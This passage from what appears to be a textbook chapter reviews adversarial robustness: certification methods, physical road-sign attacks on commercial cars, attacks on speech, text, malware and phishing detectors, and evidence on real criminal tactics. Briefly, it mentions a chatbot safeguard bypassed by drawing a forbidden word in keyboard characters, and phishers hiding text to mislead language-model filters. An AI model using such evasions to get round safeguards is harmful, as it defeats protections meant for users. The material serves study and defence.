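Bunzel himself puts a different method, MeanSparse, first. This add-on suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations, and networks using it scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. RobustBench, the list kept by Croce and colleagues, gives the same networks 73.10% and 58.92%. It records the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so a stronger attack presumably found errors that AutoAttack had missed. All six MeanSparse networks on the list score below an unmodified network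 of the same design, which suggests that the add-on made attacks harder without making the networks more robust.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports higher figures than those on the leaderboard, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, for a randomised network that had no adversarial training. The researchers averaged the attack's gradient over 20 random runs, which is the right kind of test. But RobustBench's rules exclude randomised models, and the figures aren't comparable with the others until an independent group has designed an attack for this network.

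### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 gets 99.50% of unaltered pictures right, according to Bunzel. The most robust network gets 93.68%, so it makes more than twelve times as many mistakes.

Some of that difference comes from the choice of architecture, so Bunzel also compared robust networks with published results for undefended networks of identical design. The average loss of accuracy was 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 under L2, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 8.5 for ImageNet and 14.0 for CIFAR-100. These averages may understate the loss, because about a quarter of the robust networks for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity and for CIFAR-100 had extra training data, which also improves accuracy on ordinary pictures.

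*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a more controlled comparison because it covers three ImageNet networks, each trained both ways. Their accuracy was 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% with ordinary training. With adversarial training it is 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76% on RobustBench, a loss of 8 or 9 points each.

MixedNUTS recovers some of the lost ordinary accuracy by combining the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. On ImageNet, its ordinary accuracy is 81.48%, almost three points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy is 58.50%, about one point below the leader's.

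### When the attacker breaks the rules

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of perturbation used in training. In *Mind the box* (2021), a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks classified 88.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 4.9% under an L1 attack with a budget of 12.

L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 12 lets the attacker switch 12 of the 3,072 values between black and white. The network's training included no such pictures, because the L-infinity limit allows each value to change by at most 8/255. The total change is still smaller than that limit allows, since changing every value by 8/255 adds up to about 96. Under the same L1 attack, a network trained against L2 attacks kept 26.9% accuracy, two trained against attacks in several norms at once kept about 47%, and one trained against L1 attacks kept 60.3%.

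Adversarially trained networks can do worse than ordinary ones on changes outside the limits used in training, such as bad weather. Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training does help on average across the kinds of corruption in that test set.

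A larger budget also removes much of the protection. For a small network with multi-step adversarial training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. With ten classes, always giving the same answer would score 10%. However, perfect robustness is impossible at 32/255, because Yang and colleagues found CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes that are only about 54/255 apart, and an attacker could turn both into the same picture.

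### Proof by majority vote

Every figure so far depends on how well somebody attacked the network. A certificate doesn't. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it in 2019, provides one for a classifier of any size or design:

1. Make many copies of the picture, and add fresh random noise to every value in each copy. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.
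2. Classify each copy.
3. Output the class with the most votes.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

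The proof bounds how fast the votes can shift. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, all the noisy copies move with it. For a given p_A, the winner loses the most votes if its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's direction. Its converted share then drops by r/σ, while the runner-up's rises by at most r/σ. In this worst case, a move of 0.64 shifts both converted shares by 1.28 to zero, which is a tie at 50% each. The votes shift more slowly with any other boundary, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

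In practice the owner has to estimate p_A by counting votes. If 90,000 out of 100,000 copies get the winning label, p_A is at least 0.897 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 with this noise, however robust the network is. More noise raises this maximum but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

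The network also needs training on noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares L1-norm smoothing methods, which use other kinds of noise. At an L1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, three earlier methods certified between 10.2% and 12.8% of pictures with ordinarily trained networks, hardly better than guessing, and between 55.7% and 69.8% with networks trained on noise.

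An L2 radius of 0.64 is small for a large photograph. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, changes each value by about 0.4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The radius would have to be about 6.1 to cover every L-infinity perturbation of up to 4/255, the limit used by the ImageNet leaderboard.

*CEAR* (2026) defines a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy as the share of test pictures that it gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. Ordinary accuracy was 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. A change as large as the radius, spread evenly over the picture, would shift each colour value by about 3.5 levels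 on CIFAR-10 and about one level on ImageNet.

The researchers reported these figures themselves. They report certifying 8.52% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. By the formula above, that would take more than 10¹⁶ unanimous votes per picture, so if the certificate is valid, it must rest on something other than the vote.

Smoothing is also slow, because each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. The Laplace-bridged method is reportedly nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models have the best certified accuracies on ImageNet, but take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

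The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so an owner who runs the network once per picture to save time has no guarantee. There is also a small chance, 0.1% in the example, that the sample of votes was unrepresentative and the certified radius is too large.

### Proof by intervals

Other methods give proofs with no element of chance. The simplest, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting range for each logit, layer by layer. With a budget of 0.03, the first pixel of the four-pixel cat lies between 0.57 and 0.63. The cat logit is then between 0.8 and 3.2, the dog logit between −3.2 and −0.8, and the bird logit between −7.2 and −4.8. The lowest value for cat is above the highest for either of the others, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

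The interval method calculates a range for each unit's output from the ranges in the layer before, and in a deep network these ranges usually become too wide to be useful. Suppose *x* is the change to one pixel as a fraction of the largest change allowed, so it lies between −1 and 1. One hidden unit outputs *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a second does the same with −*x*. The right class's lead is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs. Each output can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the interval method finds a lowest lead of −0.5 and can't certify the picture. But the two units are never active together, so the lead never falls below 0.5.

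Designers can train a network so that the intervals bounding its outputs stay narrow. They take the lowest logit the intervals allow for the right class and the highest for the others, and train the network to reduce the loss on this hypothetical worst case. This makes robustness easier to prove, but it also rules out many accurate networks simply because interval bounds on their outputs are too loose.

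### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound verification gets tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases. In the example with two hidden units, the verifier first checks the case where *x* is at least zero. The second unit is then always off, and the lead is at least 0.5. The lead is also at least 0.5 when *x* is at most zero. These two cases cover every value of *x*, so the picture is certified after all.

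For a larger network, the verifier computes a bound that covers all the permitted pictures and stops if the bound proves them all safe. Otherwise it picks a hidden unit that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes a bound for each. It discards the cases it can prove safe and keeps splitting the rest.

The search ends with a proof, an actual adversarial example, or no answer because time has run out. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 50 units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Good bounds usually eliminate most cases early, but this growth is why exact verification is difficult for large networks.

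### Ruling out one target class

A verifier can also prove that an attacker can't reach one particular wrong answer, even if others are within reach. It has to show that some other class always beats the target. For the target "bird" in the four-pixel classifier, the obvious choice is "cat", and the cat's lead over the bird is

cat − bird = 20(x₃ − x₂) + 6.

For the cat picture, this lead is 8. An attacker with budget ε can reduce it only by darkening pixel 3 and brightening pixel 2, and by at most 40ε, so it stays positive for every budget below 0.2. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker can easily get the answer "dog", but this inequality proves that no permitted picture can get the answer "bird".

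Separate intervals for the two logits would prove this only for budgets below 0.1, because they allow pixel 1 to be dark in the "cat" logit and bright in the "bird" logit at the same time. Verifiers avoid this inconsistency by treating the difference between two logits as a single output and looking for its lowest value.

In a network with 1,000 classes, ruling out every wrong answer takes 999 such comparisons, but ruling out one target can take just one. If no class beats the target everywhere, the verifier can split the problem into cases and use a different class in each. The proof holds only for one picture and one budget, so it can't establish a general claim such as "no photograph of a cat will ever be classified as a bird".

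### Current certified accuracies

The table shows deterministic results from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all for L-infinity changes to CIFAR-10 images. AD-CERT is the paper's own method. SortNet, an earlier design, limits how much any change to the input can move the output.

| Budget | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Interval training | 67.49% | 55.99% |
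| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Interval training | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet gets 45% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 6% for the best adversarially trained network. Few owners would accept that error rate in return for a guarantee against changes of eight levels. SortNet's certified accuracy is 40.39%, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is 73.71%. That network may have errors that no attack has found, or it may be robust in ways that no verifier can prove, and nobody knows how much each contributes to the gap. Certification works much better on MNIST digits, where AD-CERT certifies 93.98% at a budget of 0.3.

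Networks designed to limit how fast their outputs change with the input, like SortNet, can be larger than networks that need branch and bound for certification. If no logit can change by more than L per unit of input distance, and the top logit leads every other by *m*, the prediction can't change within a distance of *m*/(2L). Checking this takes a single run of the network. The title of *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), suggests that such networks now have around a billion parameters.

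When a classifier is in use, its owner sees only the altered picture. If that picture's certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the original lies within the radius and would have got the same label, though that label may have been wrong from the start. An attacker can still move a picture to where the certified radius is smaller than the budget, and then the owner can't be sure that the original would have got the same label. A certificate for one norm also doesn't cover a slight rotation of the picture, which can change nearly every pixel by more than the budget.

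## Do the attacks work outside images and outside the laboratory?

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can send the classifier an exact file. But someone who wants to fool a car's camera can only change the road sign. The camera photographs the sign from angles and distances the attacker doesn't control, and in changing light, so the classifier receives different pixel values every time. Even without a camera, rotating Athalye's first cat picture was enough to make the attack fail.

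### Making a pattern survive the camera

Suppose an attacker can brighten two spots on a stop sign by *a* and *b*, where a negative value darkens the spot. From one camera position, the classifier's score for "stop" exceeds the highest other score by 1 − 10*a* + 8*b*. From another position, the spots fall on different pixels, and the difference is 1 + 8*a* − 10*b*.

An attacker who considers only the first position brightens one spot and darkens the other by 0.06. From that position, the lead for "stop" falls to −0.08, so the attack works. From the other position, the same pattern raises the lead to 2.08, which is higher than before the attack.

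Expectation over transformation (EOT), which attackers also use against defences that make random choices, solves this problem by averaging over viewing conditions during the optimisation:

minimise over δ: average over t of [ loss(t(x + δ), target class) ].

Each t is a random change to the picture, such as a rotation, a different distance or dimmer light. At every step, the attacker draws a batch of these changes, computes the gradient through each one and follows the average. In the example, the average lead is 1 − *a* − *b*, so the attacker should brighten both spots. Brightening each by just over 0.5 fools the classifier from both positions.

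That is nine times the smallest change that works from the first position alone, which helps to explain why patterns that still work when photographed tend to be plainly visible. EOT also covers only the conditions that the attacker thought to include, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee success in all of them. In addition, a printer can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker can put a sticker on the sign but can't change the background.

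### Glasses, stickers and patches

One of the first physical attacks was on face recognition. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for another person (NIST, 2025). Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and fooled classifiers under varied physical conditions. Object detectors, which have to find the sign in a scene as well as name it, are harder to fool because they examine many overlapping boxes and the attack has to work in several of them. A later attack, ShapeShifter, was designed to fool object detectors.

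An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers only part of a scene, but within that area the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. Attackers can use patches and posters to stop a system from detecting a real road sign (a hiding attack) or to make it detect a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack).

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on commercial cars: RP2, which is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed the patterns on two public object detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars, whose software is secret.

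| Attack | Published success on the model attacked | Success of the rebuilt version | Published success on other models | Set-ups that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

### Four cars on a car-park roof

The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from four of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, including one that could recognise both. Wang and colleagues tested them on sunny afternoons on the roof of an empty car park, driving at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

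Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, two worked in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successes involved the stop-sign function of the same car. RP2 fooled this car despite having the lowest published transfer rate. FTE had the highest rate but fooled none of the cars, although its designers had reported success against a commercial car. Transfer rates between research models were evidently a poor guide to which attack would work on which car.

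Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, since an attack that works 30% of the time fails three times in a row about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so the true share may be lower.

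The researchers suggest that part of the explanation is how the cars use their detections. In three of the four cars, the system kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. These cars reacted to a sign even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign at each, it succeeds only 35% of the time. An attack that makes the system detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once, so with just a 10% chance at each moment it succeeds 65% of the time.

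When Wang and colleagues included this memory in their measure of success, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory can't explain the differences between these four cars, because the one car without it resisted all six set-ups and the car that missed its stop signs had it.

### What counts as a small change to a sound?

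A sound recording is a long list of numbers, like a picture, so gradient attacks apply to it directly. Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can alter a recording so that it sounds very similar to the original but a speech recogniser transcribes it as any text the attacker chooses. This is much harder than making an image classifier pick a chosen class out of 1,000, because the attacker has to get a whole sentence right.

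For audio, a "small" perturbation is one that is hard to hear, and a natural way to measure it is by its loudness relative to the recording. If the largest change is a hundredth of the recording's peak, the perturbation is 40 decibels quieter. This measure only approximates human judgement, since a faint hiss is easier to hear in a pause than under loud music. A recording played through a loudspeaker also picks up echoes and background noise before it reaches the microphone, so an attacker who can't supply the file directly has to find a perturbation that works on average across different rooms.

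### Changing words but not the meaning

To fool a text classifier, an attacker has to replace, misspell or add words, because a word can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel can. Any of these edits may change what the sentence means. A method called HotFlip still uses gradients to choose the replacement. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the attacker can estimate how much a swap will raise the loss by multiplying the difference between the two words' lists by the gradient.

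Suppose a classifier of film reviews represents "dull" as (0.1, 0.5), "slow" as (0.3, 0.4) and "brilliant" as (0.9, 0.1), and the gradient at the word "dull" is (2, −1). Changing "dull" to "slow" should raise the loss by about 0.5, and changing it to "brilliant" by about 2.0. But changing it to "brilliant" also changes the true class, because it turns a bad review into a good one. The attacker therefore has to choose among words with nearly the same meaning, which leaves far fewer options than an image attack has.

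The number of changed characters is a poor measure of how large a change to text is. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The drawing changes almost every character without changing what the request means.

Hummel and colleagues also tried simple edits on a text-message spam filter with 98.75% accuracy. They changed "network customer" to "netw0rk cust0mer", inserted spaces and added "Thanks for your time." None of the edited spam messages got through. Their attacks on digit images had worked well, so they conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because they optimised the image attacks against the network but fixed the text edits in advance.

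### A program that still has to run

In malware, the size of a change hardly matters, because victims don't read the code. A criminal can easily add a thousand unused functions to a program. But the altered program must still run and do its damage, which rules out many of the changes that a gradient-based attack would otherwise make. Biggio and colleagues faced a simple form of this problem in 2013, when they could safely add objects to a PDF but not remove them.

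Classifiers of this kind usually work on a list of measurements, or features, and the features depend on one another. Suppose a network monitor records the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. A malicious connection has 10 packets and 1,000 bytes, so the average is 100 bytes. An attack that treats the features as independent might raise the packet count to 12 and leave the other two values unchanged. No connection can have these values, because 12 packets averaging 100 bytes contain 1,200 bytes.

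According to NIST, a framework called FENCE builds such dependencies into a gradient attack, and Sheatsley and colleagues learn the rules from data and move each adversarial example to the nearest point that obeys them. Both groups found that image attacks produced impossible inputs when used unchanged. Pierazzi and colleagues instead searched over changes to the program itself, which they call the problem space, and built working adversarial examples of Android malware.

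Gradients can still guide such a search. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, notes that a gradient attack on the features is usable if someone can build a program with those features. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the attack uses the gradient to shortlist which values to change, then tests candidates and keeps the best. Testing more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the most important positions. An attacker without gradients could pick candidates at random and run the same search.

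### What do criminals do?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, and found no evidence that adversarial examples had caused any incident.

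They then examined data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. According to NIST's summary of the study, the detector had marked 4,600 pages as uncertain, and the researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial examples. The attackers had made them without optimisation, using methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

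In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues put the number of uncertain pages at 9,000 for July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the researchers then looked at a small subset of the rest. We therefore can't conclude that about 2% of uncertain pages are adversarial.

Two researchers inspected each of the 100 pages and worked out how it might have evaded the detector. The most common tactics were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), while only three used masking. Some pages combined several tactics. Yuan, Hao and colleagues used these pages in a later experiment and point out in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) that only the attackers could confirm the list. A blurry logo, for example, may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy.

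A sample of pages that such a detector is unsure about would also miss the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that measures how closely a page resembles those of known brands. It treats the page as phishing if its confidence in a match is high and as harmless if the confidence is low, and only pages in between go to a human analyst. An optimised attack that pushed the confidence low enough would therefore never reach the analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues say that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet.

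A larger study also found simple tactics. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, which defeats any detector that identifies the brand by its logo. Another page displayed "FACEBOOK" in capitals and a different font. The pages came from industry phishing reports, so the study doesn't depend on one detector's list of uncertain cases, but it misses pages that nobody reported.

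Fraud against face recognition has been similarly low-tech. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in order to claim unemployment benefits. Many involved masks, or pictures or videos of someone else, though some used deepfakes, which require machine learning. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

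Researchers have carried out more sophisticated attacks on commercial products, bypassing Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, among others. NIST notes that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks by criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. It points out that when academics attack a live product without malice, it may be unclear who else would want to.

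Similarly, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both describe gradient attacks on network intrusion detection as impractical. The 2026 paper explains that outsiders can neither see nor query the model, and that the features constrain each other. Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so they add reasons but no independent evidence about what criminals do.

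A recent case resembles the spam attacks of 2004. IT Brew reported in 2026 that phishers were padding their emails with large amounts of hidden, harmless text to mislead filters based on language models. The email security company Sublime Security had spotted the tactic. Unlike in 2004, the recipient can't see the added words, but attackers still don't need to compute a gradient.

### Why simple methods are enough

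A commercial detector is rarely a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer. The detector doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message triggered the response or whether a model was involved. This removes the feedback that black-box attacks depend on.

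Query counts also leave out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who is paid by results might well prefer the faster method. Research papers seldom consider the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave any cost in dollars.

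Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a quoted discussion that the optimisation takes few of the resources needed for an attack, and that most go into building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature.

### Does the change have to be imperceptible?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that attackers seldom need imperceptible changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which works on every model and on human drivers. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) agrees that real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to imperceptible changes, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the usual small-perturbation rules apply to deployed systems.

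Small-norm tests still measure how reliable a model is in the worst case. A phisher controls every pixel of a fake page, so they can make tiny changes as well as larger ones. A network that gets every picture wrong at a budget of 8/255 can't do better against an attacker with the same knowledge and more freedom. A good score is less informative, because a network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when the attacker changes a few pixels completely, as the L1 attack in the previous section showed. The argument is also weaker for road signs, because nobody can alter a sign precisely enough to shift its pixels in a camera's image by two levels.

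On phishing pages, a larger change can be harder for people to notice than a smaller one. Yuan and colleagues told 470 people that their study was about phishing, then asked them to judge web pages. Participants recognised 83–87% of the fake pages with added typing errors, but only 46–57% of those with a replaced background, even though replacing the background changes far more pixels.

They also spotted the pages that real phishers had got past the commercial detector more often than ordinary phishing pages. The two sets came from different sources, so the evasion tactics may not be the only reason. But if blurred logos and odd backgrounds do make victims suspicious, phishers lose money by using them and would gain from subtler changes. *Raze to the ground* (2023) altered only the HTML of phishing pages, without affecting how they looked or worked, and severely reduced the performance of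 leading research detectors with just 30 queries. Phishers would have a reason to adopt such methods if commercial detectors began to catch the crude ones.
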